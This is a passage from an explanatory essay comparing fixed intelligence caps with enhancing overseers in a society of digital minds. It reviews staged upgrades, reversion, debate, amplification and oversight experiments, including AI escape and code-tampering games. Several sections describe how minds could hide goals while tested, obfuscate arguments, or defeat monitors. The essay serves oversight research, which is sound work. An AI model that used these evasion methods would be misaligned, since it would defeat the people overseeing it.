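# Enhancing the overseers in step with citizens, as an alternative to fixed caps on intelligence

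## What would it mean to upgrade the overseers instead of capping everyone?

A digital person is a mind that runs as software and counts as a person, such as an emulation of a human brain or an artificial intelligence whose interests matter morally for their own sake. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI qualifies. Still, writers have spent more than two decades considering how a society of digital persons might keep the peace. Its members could greatly increase their own intelligence, while biological people can increase theirs only slightly.

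One proposed safeguard is a fixed cap, a legal limit on individual cognitive capability that does not rise over time. The alternative is to let citizens, who may be digital or biological persons, keep growing more capable, and to enhance their overseers too in the hope that the overseers can stay ahead. The overseers are the collective bodies whose job is to watch citizens and to detect and stop dangerous uses of intelligence.

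### Why one mind could endanger the rest

Enhancement here means any change that lets a mind, or a group of minds, work out more. Software minds could be enhanced with faster hardware, more memory, better algorithms, better tools, or extra copies working in parallel. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), then researchers at Oxford, tentatively claim in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. For example, if a mind ran a hundred times faster than its neighbours, it would have more than three months of thinking time for each day of theirs.

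Greater intelligence is not a threat in itself, since people live among others who outthink them and mostly come to no harm. But in a digital society the gap can be larger and open faster, and an attacker stands to gain more. Bostrom and Shulman point out that where most of the population and the economy sit inside computers, a successful break-in could amount to mass murder or the mass rewriting of minds. It could also be profitable, because an intruder who replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the hardware intact takes over its production, whereas bombing a country destroys what it produces. Exact copies of a mind add another weakness, because an attacker can experiment on one copy until some manipulation works and then use it on all the others.

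### The case for a fixed cap, and the complaint against it

The best argument for a fixed cap is that it bounds the worst case with a simple rule. If no individual may exceed a known level, society can estimate the most that a single hostile mind could do and build its defences to match. It doesn't have to forecast the behaviour of a mind ten times more capable than any yet seen, or keep its overseers ahead of its citizens year after year. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a related argument for closing the gates to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and building other things instead, but it is about which machines humanity should build, while a cap on citizens would limit what people may do to their own minds.

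A cap limits each individual's intelligence, but a thousand minds at the cap can still act together. Bostrom and Shulman expect that copying will make very tight groups possible, with identically motivated members who would sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. A cap also still requires overseers, since somebody has to inspect the hardware for minds that have broken the limit. But it limits how capable those inspectors need to be, at least against individuals.

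The objection to a fixed cap is that it holds everyone at one level indefinitely, the harmless along with the dangerous. The people who set the cap also choose the level at the start, when they know least about what lies above it, and the cap may deny their successors the intelligence needed to work out how to lift it safely. Bostrom and Shulman warn in general terms against making many specific permanent choices early, and they suggest that everybody should have the option of developing along "posthuman" paths. The objection is strongest when the cap is indefinite, and a cap that came up for review after thirty years would be much easier to defend. Upgrading the overseers can be seen as a cap with a stated condition for raising it.

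### The moving ceiling

A moving ceiling is a limit on citizens that rises as the overseers' own capability rises. It needs a measure of capability, a required lead, and an authority that releases citizens' upgrades. Write *O* for the overseers' measured capability and *k* for the required lead, expressed as a ratio greater than one. The ceiling is then

*C* = *O* / *k*

and the authority releases an upgrade only if the citizen who receives it would still stand at or below *C*. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the overseers score 100 and *k* is 1.25. The ceiling is 80, and a citizen at 70 who applies for an upgrade to 110 gets a refusal. If the overseers later reach 150, the ceiling rises to 120 and the same application succeeds. A fixed cap is the special case in which *C* never changes, whatever happens to *O*.

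The capability gap is how far the overseers are ahead of the most capable citizens (a lead) or behind them (a lag). A single overall score can miss dangerous skills. A citizen who scores 80 overall might score 130 at persuasion or at finding flaws in software, and either skill could be enough to do serious damage. A cautious ceiling would therefore apply to each dangerous skill separately. It also isn't obvious how to score a group of overseers against an individual. A thousand inspectors of modest ability may search records better than any single genius but still fail to follow a plan the genius devised. Test scores may also be unreliable, because a citizen who wants room to grow has a reason to do badly.

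A fixed cap shares most of these difficulties, but its measure has to work at only one level. A moving ceiling is much harder to measure because the test must stay meaningful at levels no one has reached yet.

The formula doesn't settle what should happen if the overseers lose capability through sabotage or a failed upgrade. *C* would fall, leaving some citizens above it. Shrinking those citizens' minds would be brutal. The milder rule is to stop releasing upgrades until the overseers recover, but then the required lead is only a condition for granting upgrades and no longer guarantees that the overseers are ahead.

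### Two ways of staying ahead

The proposal has two versions, with different risks. In the overseers-first version, the overseers receive each enhancement before citizens do, and the ceiling on citizens' intelligence rises only after someone confirms that the overseers are still trustworthy. If the overseers' next upgrade turns out to be unsafe, the ceiling becomes a fixed cap until someone solves the problem.

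The pursuit version has no legal ceiling. Citizens grow as they please, without waiting for approval, and the overseers try to keep up. The required lead becomes a target for the overseers' budget and research. But delays in upgrading the overseers now leave society less protected. If the leading citizens double their capability every year and the overseers receive each improvement six months late, the overseers trail by a factor of about 1.4 for as long as the delay lasts (the growth rate is again only illustrative). Whether the overseers could ever catch up depends on how growth works, particularly on whether being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead.

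Only the overseers-first version is a close substitute for a fixed cap. A fixed cap limits a hostile citizen's absolute capability, while the moving ceiling limits it only relative to the overseers, as both become more capable. The moving ceiling is just as safe only if a given lead gives the same protection at every level of capability. If attack gets easier relative to defence as minds improve, a constant ratio would give steadily less safety, and *k* would have to grow too.

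### Older relatives of the idea

The oldest well-known relative of this proposal grew out of a science-fiction novel, Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live as citizens of many separate "polises", each with its own operating system. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) argues that such an arrangement probably wouldn't stay peaceful. If new polises keep appearing, each grown from its own superintelligence, most may turn out well, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor. If attack is stronger than defence, the aggressor will take over everyone who isn't protected by an existing superintelligence. If defence is stronger, the result may be worse, because no outsider could stop a polis whose rulers torture trillions of victims.

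Yudkowsky's answer was the Sysop Scenario, in which a benevolent superintelligence becomes the single operating system underlying the Solar System. It would have what is now called root access, the technical power to alter, pause or delete any process in a computer system, including minds. Yudkowsky wanted no cap on anyone, and hoped every person could keep growing in mind and intelligence without end. The Sysop would restrict acts instead. A citizen could do anything with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes once nobody needs it.

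The Sysop is a single mind, while the overseers of the moving ceiling are a collective. It stays ahead because it reached superintelligence first and runs the machinery everyone else depends on, so it doesn't need a schedule tying its upgrades to theirs. The larger difference is in the grounds for trust. Yudkowsky thought an AI could safely gain as much power as it could, as fast as it could, but he said this depended strictly on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power. That claim could not justify trusting overseers that included emulated human brains. He also treated the Sysop as a means to be judged by its predicted results, and accepted that if no single entity can be trusted with power, a good AI would have to favour several independent civilisations.

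The same book contains something closer to a moving limit, in a passage on how an AI under development should regulate its own growth. Yudkowsky proposed counting the self-improvements the AI made while no programmers were watching. After 50,000 of them, the AI would stop pursuing growth for its own sake and call the programmers so that they could catch up. At 51,000, it would go into stasis until they arrived. The AI's permitted growth therefore depends on the programmers' attention, but the programmers themselves never get any smarter.

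In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched an "AI Nanny" roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a large force of robots, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission. It would also have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and an order to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel's 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allows for a version that would permanently forestall the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

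The AI Nanny keeps its lead by barely changing and holding everything else below it, so it is much closer to a fixed cap with an expiry date than to a moving ceiling. Goertzel designed it this way because he thought that keeping a mind's goals intact through radical self-modification posed very thorny philosophical and engineering problems, which a mind that hardly changes would mostly avoid. LessWrong's reference page *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making such a system safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully benevolent superintelligence. Whoever is right about the AI Nanny, a moving ceiling cannot avoid these problems by limiting change. Its overseers must be enhanced repeatedly, and each enhancement risks corruption, meaning an unwanted shift in their goals or loyalties.

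Nick Bostrom addressed that danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the name "institution design". He imagined an organisation of many digital minds that gradually becomes more intelligent, with a few members receiving each enhancement first while unenhanced colleagues examine them. This organisation is a collective body, unlike the Sysop and the AI Nanny. But its checks only test whether its own members have kept their goals, and the design doesn't set a pace for a surrounding population that is also becoming more intelligent.

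### What the nearest texts leave out

Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* covers the rights, policing and modification of digital minds, but it proposes no cap on intelligence. They want superintelligent digital minds to exist, thrive and play a major part in shaping the future. But they say freedom of thought would need adapting for AIs with superhuman powers of thought, much as campaign finance law limits what billionaires may do with their freedom of speech. They suggest restricting certain kinds of mental modification and letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a change and veto it. These safeguards mainly protect people from coercion, manipulation and their own mistakes. A ban on rewriting someone's loyalties, for example, would not limit how intelligent that person could become.

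Another of Bostrom and Shulman's claims comes closer to the overseers-first version, because it supports a restriction that lasts as long as the enforcers are too weak. They think that misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals conflict with what their makers intended) could threaten civilisation until law enforcement is good enough to defend against them, and that extra measures, such as regulating the creation of these AIs, may be necessary in the meantime. But they apply this reasoning to one critical period and to the making of new minds. They don't extend it to a standing rule that lets existing citizens grow further each time the enforcers become more capable.

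A more recent book, *Liberty by Design*, makes a parallel argument about human government. It argues that better laws will not restrain an executive branch that has superintelligence unless oversight and enforcement also improve, so legislatures and courts should use AI to scale up their own scrutiny while humans stay in charge. The argument covers oversight of the state and industry, but does not address private individuals enhancing their own minds.

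Very little has been written about this exact proposal, in which the enhancement of collective overseers sets the pace for everyone else's. Most relevant work comes from related subjects: experiments in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, the record of human regulators, and political theory about who guards the guardians.

Upgrading the overseers raises three doubts that are hard to settle. First, the overseers might lose their lead whatever they do, or an upgrade that preserves it might make them disloyal. Second, whoever decides when the overseers grow, by how much and at whose expense would also have power over every citizen's future. Third, the arrangement may not disperse power at all. People who favour a cap mostly want to prevent any mind from becoming far more powerful than the rest, and this arrangement deliberately creates a body that is.

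## How could an oversight body be made more intelligent without changing its loyalties?

A collective can become more intelligent by adding members, running them faster, giving them better tools, improving how it combines their judgments, or altering their minds. Altering minds carries most of the risk of corruption, so it is worth seeing how much more intelligent the overseers could become through the other four methods alone.

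None of the four methods is entirely safe. New members can outvote old ones, and if the new members are all copies of one mind, the majority will share that mind's loyalties. Extra speed doesn't change a mind's design, but a member running a hundred times faster would live through a century of office in one calendar year, and someone's loyalties would very likely shift in that time. A tool that does most of the members' thinking is in effect an unappointed overseer. Changes to procedure are probably the easiest to make and to reverse.

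### Adding members

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about groups that decide by majority vote. It applies to questions with two answers, one of them correct, such as whether a citizen is building a weapon. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right and that members err independently. If that chance is above one half, the group becomes more likely to reach the right answer as it grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If the chance is below one half, adding members makes the group less accurate, so a single member does best.

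As an illustration, the binomial distribution gives these figures for how often the majority is right:

| Each member is right | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 37% | 16% |
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 70% of the time | 92% | over 99.9% |

Growing from 11 to 101 members makes a body's majority vote much more accurate if each member is right 60% of the time, but much less accurate if each is right only 45% of the time. Ignorance alone wouldn't lower members to 45%, because tossing a coin would make them right half the time. But a citizen who is good at disguise might do it by making dangerous projects look harmless, and recruiting more overseers would then make the body wrong more often.

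Adding members also improves a body's decisions less than making its existing members more able. If eleven members judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. Raising each member's accuracy to 70% raises the majority's to 92%, and a body of 60% members would need nearly fifty people to match that.

### Shared mistakes

Condorcet's result depends on independence, and overseers who share an education, a design or a supplier of upgrades will tend to be wrong together. The cost follows from a variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) (an LLM, or large language model, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text). If *ρ* is the average correlation between two members' errors, then *N* members carry about as much information as

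*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.2, for illustration, 101 members are worth 4.8 independent members, and no amount of recruiting takes the figure past 5.

Nobody can measure *ρ* for digital overseers, but researchers have measured it for language models that judge other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two or two and a half independent votes. Their majority was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voters would have been. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), even a unanimous verdict from ten judges was worth only about 3.5 independent votes. Differences in model family, instruction style or training run did not eliminate the shared errors.

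A group's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models gave the right answer 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted because the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

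Enhancement may make members more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means the two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third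 expected by chance. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

An upgrade could therefore improve every overseer and still weaken the body. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives how accurate a very large group becomes when a hidden common factor sways all its members. If each is right with probability *a*, the majority is right with probability

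Φ(Φ⁻¹(*a*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *ρ* is now the share of the variation in members' leanings that comes from the common factor. Suppose, again for illustration, that members are right 70% of the time and *ρ* is 0.2. Their majority is right about 88% of the time. A shared upgrade then lifts each member to 75% but raises *ρ* to 0.5, and the majority's accuracy falls to 83%. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a similar effect among AI agents in financial markets, where more capable models behave more alike and the risk to the whole system can rise as a result.

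This evidence has limits. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice tests and did not show that greater capability causes the similarity. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites work by Gorecki and Hardt that found meaningful differences between models, and found that it is rare for every model to wrongly reject the same person. Language models also learn from overlapping text, whereas emulations of a hundred people would draw on different upbringings. But a hundred copies of one emulation would probably be less independent than the language models are.

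### Bostrom's staged upgrade

Changing how a mind works can easily change what it wants. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, notes that the drug MDMA may temporarily increase empathy and the hormone oxytocin may temporarily increase trust, though the effects vary widely with the circumstances. An enhancement that improved an overseer's memory but also made him more trusting would make him easier to deceive, and his colleagues might not notice until someone had deceived him.

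Bostrom's method for catching such side effects begins with members who already have good motives, for instance emulations of well-meaning people. Only a few of them receive each new enhancement at first. A panel of colleagues without it then studies its effects on them. Once the panel is satisfied that the enhancement doesn't corrupt, the rest of the body receives it, and the process repeats with the next one.

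If the panel finds corruption, the other members do not receive the enhancement. The corrupted members receive no further enhancements and are excluded from key decisions, at least until the whole body has advanced far enough to readmit them safely. Bostrom also mentions pausing them, resetting them to an earlier state or killing them. He hopes that they could not seize power in the meantime, because they are a small minority inside an institution that the others run. If each enhancement is small enough, the judges are only slightly less capable than the enhanced colleagues they judge.

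Upgrades are staged so that most members are still free of any flaw when the panel delivers its verdict. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of voters with a hidden switch. When the switch is off, they err independently at one rate, and when it is on, they all err at another. Without staging, a flawed upgrade would reach everyone on the same day and turn the switch on. If one upgrade in ten had a flaw that made each member wrong nine times out of ten, then one time in ten the whole body would be wrong about almost everything, however many members it had.

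This is also a reason for the overseers to be a collective. Bostrom observes that a single artificial system could weigh several perspectives without containing several minds. But it would be harder for such a system to judge the results of a change by its earlier standards, because it would have no unchanged members to do the judging.

When the authority sets the moving ceiling, it should count only members the panel has cleared toward the body's measured capability, *O*, because a brilliant overseer of uncertain loyalty may be working for the other side.

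Software minds also allow better trials than any hospital can run. The body could copy a member, enhance one copy, leave the other alone and give both the same cases. But each copy would be a person, and Bostrom warns that research on emulations raises ethical problems that a consent form would not entirely remove. He fears these problems could slow the study of motives in particular. Emulations might then reach dangerous levels of intelligence before anyone had learned to test their goals properly.

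The panel's voting rule matters a lot. Suppose nine reviewers each have a 30% chance of spotting a well-hidden corruption, and they err independently. A majority will spot it only about 10% of the time. If a single objection is enough to stop the upgrade, the panel catches the corruption 96% of the time. But if each reviewer also objects to a sound upgrade 10% of the time, the same rule blocks 61% of sound upgrades. These figures are invented, but every panel would face this trade-off, and neither rule would help if all nine shared a blind spot. A sensible compromise is to let any reviewer halt an upgrade and then have the panel examine the reasons for the objection. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* recommends something similar for groups of AI agents, which is to check the reasoning behind the answers as well as count them.

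### Taking an upgrade back

Reversion means restoring a digital mind to an earlier saved state. The body would save a copy of each member before an upgrade, and if the panel later found that the member had become corrupt, it could replace the member with the saved copy. Human institutions have no equivalent, since a government can dismiss a corrupt judge but can't restore his earlier character.

Bostrom wants the threat of reversion to last. A panel of unmodified original peers would keep reviewing members even after the panel had certified them as sound and they had received several more enhancements. Some members must therefore never be enhanced. For example, if each enhancement added 10% to capability, then after ten of them the original members would be judging colleagues about 2.6 times as capable as themselves. They would no longer have the reassurance of judging someone only slightly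 more capable.

Keeping the saved states intact looks feasible. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve stored values for millions or even billions of years with hardly any risk of error. Copies in many locations would survive everything except a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction. Overseers would have to guard against deliberate destruction, because a corrupted member has a strong motive to find his saved state and erase or alter it. Nobody who has received an upgrade should be able to write to the archive.

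Reversion restores an overseer's mind but doesn't undo his actions. If he was corrupted and leaked the list of suspects, they still have it. A full record of what he did would at least help his colleagues repair the damage. Bostrom recommends such a "flight recorder" for AIs under development, kept on a medium that can't be rewritten. Reversion also erases everything the overseer has learned and become since the save, which is a lot to take from a colleague on suspicion alone.

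Raising the citizens' ceiling also makes the overseers' upgrade harder to reverse. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, an upgrade takes the overseers from 100 to 150, the ceiling rises from 80 to 120, and some citizens grow to 120. If the panel then discovers that the upgrade corrupts overseers, reversing it would return them to 100, below some of the citizens they are supposed to watch. Society would have to choose between corrupt overseers and weak ones, and the panel would be under pressure to explain the evidence away. Reversal is easy only while the ceiling stays down, which is a good reason to wait a long time between clearing the overseers and releasing the citizens' upgrades.

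Reverting most of a body's hundred members would be harder than reverting five, because it would be more like putting down a revolt than carrying out an administrative task. Bostrom asks whether the institution could withstand the opposition if most of its most intelligent members proved corrupt and the humans in charge tried to undo many past enhancements. He thinks this is implausible in human societies, past or present, but less clear in a society of software, where supervisors could have the technical power to pause or revert their subordinates at will.

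### What the tests can miss

Bostrom says the accuracy of the panel's tests limits how safe this arrangement can be. The panel can validate a test only on existing minds, and must then apply it to minds more capable than any of them.

Kim and colleagues found a simple version of this problem. When a language model graded other models' answers using its own as the key, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It marked right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An unenhanced panel might make the same mistake about loyalty. An enhanced colleague who correctly sees that a long-standing rule does harm could look just like one who has turned against the institution to people who still believe in the rule.

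Reviewers may also be too lenient with colleagues who resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others and found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a more capable model from another family only 67%. A panel of near-copies could trust an upgraded colleague partly because he makes the same kinds of mistakes they do. The panel might also notice that he has changed more readily than strangers would, but these experiments did not test that.

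Bostrom's remedy for the problem of range is to take small steps and run each test for a long time. Small steps help because the panel never has to apply its tests far beyond the minds it validated them on, but they also require more trials. For example, doubling the overseers' capability takes eight steps of 10% or about 35 steps of 2%. If each trial lasts six months, that is four years with the larger steps and more than seventeen with the smaller ones. It may also be hard to keep the steps small. Bostrom notes that seemingly small changes to an artificial agent's algorithms or architecture might greatly improve its performance, so a cautious edit to the code could still produce a mind well outside the tested range.

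Long trials are good at catching faults that appear at random. If a flawed upgrade makes an overseer act disloyally once in every thousand opportunities, a trial with a thousand opportunities will miss it 37% of the time, and one with three thousand only 5% of the time (again an illustration). *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that random failures matter. It splits AI models' errors into a consistent part, which recurs on every attempt, and a part that varies between attempts. The varying part grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size was mixed, though in several settings the larger, more capable models were more erratic. If corrupted overseers fail like that, a long enough trial will expose them. But the paper studied errors on tasks, and a change of allegiance may not behave in the same way.

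Some flaws may be too subtle for any single trial to detect. Bostrom worries that the body could be corrupted gradually, through many upgrades that each looked sound, and that this would become apparent only once it was superintelligent. He proposes to reduce this risk by continuing the tests across many steps while the unmodified originals observe. They could then compare a colleague's current version with the one they knew at the start, which a panel that saw only the latest step could not do.

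Small steps and long trials do little about deception. Bostrom points out that human-level minds can strategise and might hide certain goals while they are being watched. An overseer who knows how long his trial will last can behave perfectly until it ends, and a longer trial only makes him wait longer. A trial can expose a problem if the overseer misbehaves, but it can't rule one out.

Bostrom would therefore make the testing permanent, with members at each level of capability watching those somewhat above them. He also suggests some methods that are possible only if the members are software. Supervisors could place a subordinate in a realistic simulation and offer him a place in a conspiracy, or listen to his internal monologue. Both are more promising than waiting for him to misbehave in the real world. But a simulation works only if he can't tell that it is one, and an upgrade that makes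 him more intelligent probably makes him better at telling.

A failed trial should also lower the panel's confidence in its next approval. Bostrom tentatively suggests that someone who has been certain *N* times that a system was now safe, and wrong every time, should put the chance of safety no higher than 1/(*N* + 1) the next time. Under this rule, a panel that had mistakenly cleared three supposedly repaired versions of the same upgrade should be at most 25% confident that the fourth was safe, however good it looked.

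These precautions take time, and Bostrom accepts that a project using them could fall behind in a race. Under a moving ceiling, the delay mainly makes citizens wait longer, but in the pursuit version the overseers would be under pressure to shorten the trials just when the citizens are becoming harder to watch.

Staged upgrading would thus deal fairly well with accidents, such as an upgrade that leaves an overseer too trusting. It is much weaker against a mind that has become disloyal and knows it is being tested. Bostrom doesn't claim that the design can only add safety, because every added part brings new ways to fail. With the panel, for example, a citizen who wanted to corrupt the overseers could concentrate on a handful of reviewers, and whoever appoints those reviewers has strong influence over the result.

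### Strengthening overseers with trusted helpers

Another approach gives the overseer better help without changing its mind's workings. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version, iterated amplification, as a way to train AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge. A human expert splits a question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of the current AI and combines their answers. The AI then learns to give this team's answers without help. Copies of the improved AI join the expert for the next round, which makes the team stronger too.

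At first the AI answers at random and the expert does all the work. Once it has learned to answer simple questions, the expert can use it on slightly harder ones. At each point the expert and AI together are meant to be modestly more intelligent than the AI alone, so the AI always has a more capable teacher. If all goes well, the final system approximates a vast team of copies of the expert. The expert's values are supposed to enter through how he splits questions and weighs the answers, since nobody writes the goal down anywhere else.

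Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network and finding the root of a tree. A short hand-written program took the place of the human expert. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiments showed that the process could be stable without an outside source of right answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real problems in this way.

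*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a form of amplification that is closer to Bostrom's method. The human and the AI helpers together inspect the AI in training whenever it changes, so the last trusted version helps to check the next, as in a staged upgrade. But Bostrom's body becomes more intelligent by enhancing its own members, and must then check whether they are still loyal, whereas amplification adds intelligence only through the helpers and keeps an unaltered human in charge.

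For an oversight body, this would mean giving unaltered members more and better assistants. A bad upgrade could still distort the members' verdicts, though it would leave their loyalties intact. The assistants are copies of one system and share its flaws, so asking ten of them for an opinion offers almost no protection against those flaws. The unaltered overseer also does a smaller share of the work over time. Christiano and colleagues expected that the AI might eventually take over even the choice of useful sub-questions. In their experiments, a second model already reduced the expert's workload by imitating the expert's decisions.

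Researchers have done little since to show that the method works outside toy problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) says that having humans split up tasks is hard to scale to complex ones. Researchers have largely turned to debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places much of its hope for better supervision in debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions iterated amplification as a way to produce training signals, which is a narrower job than overseeing a system already in use.

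A dishonest AI can also cheat schemes that break hard questions into easier ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that it can split an easy question into sub-questions so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, even if the opponent knows there is one. This tactic arose without prompting in earlier experiments on debate. The paper offers a new form of debate that reduces the problem while keeping the efficiency of the original scheme. In an oversight body, a corrupted assistant could use the same tactic on a perfectly loyal overseer, who would approve a dangerous project because every part of the case he could check was true.

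## Must overseers be more intelligent than those they oversee?

The moving ceiling keeps every citizen below the overseers because it assumes that overseers need a lead in intelligence. People often oversee others without one. A club player can enforce the rules of chess against a world champion, and an auditor can catch a cleverer embezzler. If digital overseers could do the same, the required lead *k* could be close to one or even below it, and citizens wouldn't have to wait for the overseers' next upgrade. The assumption is reasonable for some of the overseers' work but unnecessary for the rest.

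### Rating overseers like chess players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chances of success change with the capability gap between it and the system it oversees. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. They set language models against each other in four games, in which one side attempts something that the overseer tries to stop. They gave each model one rating for overseeing and another for getting past an overseer.

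These were Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400))

An overseer whose rating equals the opponent's wins 50% of the time, one who is 200 points behind wins 24%, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%. The formula is symmetric, so an overseer with a 400-point lead still loses about one game in eleven. Even a large lead would be poor protection against a crime that society must prevent every time.

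Skill at one game isn't the same as general capability. Engels and colleagues took the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and fitted skill at each game against them. They expected three stages. While a model is too weak to play at all, a small gain in general capability doesn't improve its play. Past some threshold its skill rises steadily, until it plays as well as anyone can and stops improving. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. Similarly, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much cleverer. If an oversight task is like that, the overseers only have to be good enough at it, and being more intelligent than those they oversee adds nothing.

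None of the four oversight games was as simple as noughts and crosses. The important measure in them is the slope, which is how much a model's rating in the game rises for each extra point of general capability. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to work out through discussion which player is secretly killing the others. More capable models did better in both roles, but the slope was steeper for the villagers, who were the overseers. In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and the overseer judged between them. The judges' ratings rose with general capability on three of the four sets of questions, while the debaters' hardly changed.

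In the third game, one model tampered with a computer program and the overseer had to notice. Added intelligence helped the tamperer more than the overseer. Stronger models' tampering was no harder to spot, but more of their altered programs worked, so they won more often. The fourth game was a role-played escape from a company's control. Extra capability helped the overseer but made little difference to the AI trying to escape.

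Whether a constant lead gives constant protection depends on the slopes. Suppose each extra point of general capability adds half a point to the overseers' skill at some task and a whole point to the citizens'. If both sides then gain 400 points of general capability, the citizens gain 200 points on the overseers at that task. An even contest becomes one that the overseers win only 24% of the time, even though their lead in general capability hasn't shrunk. To keep the contest even, the overseers would have to gain two points of general capability for every point the citizens gained. Where the overseers' slope is the steeper one, as it was in Mafia, shared growth would make the overseers safer and *k* could fall over time.

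### Chains of weaker overseers

An overseer who is far behind might still succeed through nested oversight, a chain in which each trusted level checks a slightly more capable one, which then checks the next. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance that such a chain could successfully oversee a player 400 points above the first overseer in general capability. Every check has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance.

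| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Tampering with a program | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

More steps don't always help. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage at a task over opponents of equal general capability, with a slope of one for both sides. A single overseer then has an even chance against a citizen whose general capability is 400 points higher. If a level halfway between them joins the chain, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, a modest gain. Without the overseers' advantage at the task, a single overseer wins 9% of the time, a chain of two checks 6%, and a chain of four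 less than 2%. Each step is easier than the one big jump, but there are more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues found that, in general, a single step works best when the task favours the overseen at equal capability. Dividing a large gap into small ones, as staged upgrades do, therefore helps only if each check already favours the checker.

These percentages are weak evidence about digital persons. Engels and colleagues ran only single contests, and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps were independent and the slopes stayed the same. Their models' general ratings ranged from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT, so the 400-point gap is wider than the whole range they tested. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since. The models were also told to play a part, and a model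 acting out an escape may behave quite differently from a mind that wants to escape.

Nobody appears to have replicated these results with newer models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which looks for deception in negotiations between unequal models, restates and builds on them but does not rerun the games. The finding most likely to hold is that the value of a lead varies greatly between tasks, though the specific percentages could easily change.

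### What a weak checker can prove

Computer scientists have proved a more optimistic result. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls, and a woman with normal sight claims that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then asks her whether he did. If the balls differ, she can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. So after twenty correct answers he can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

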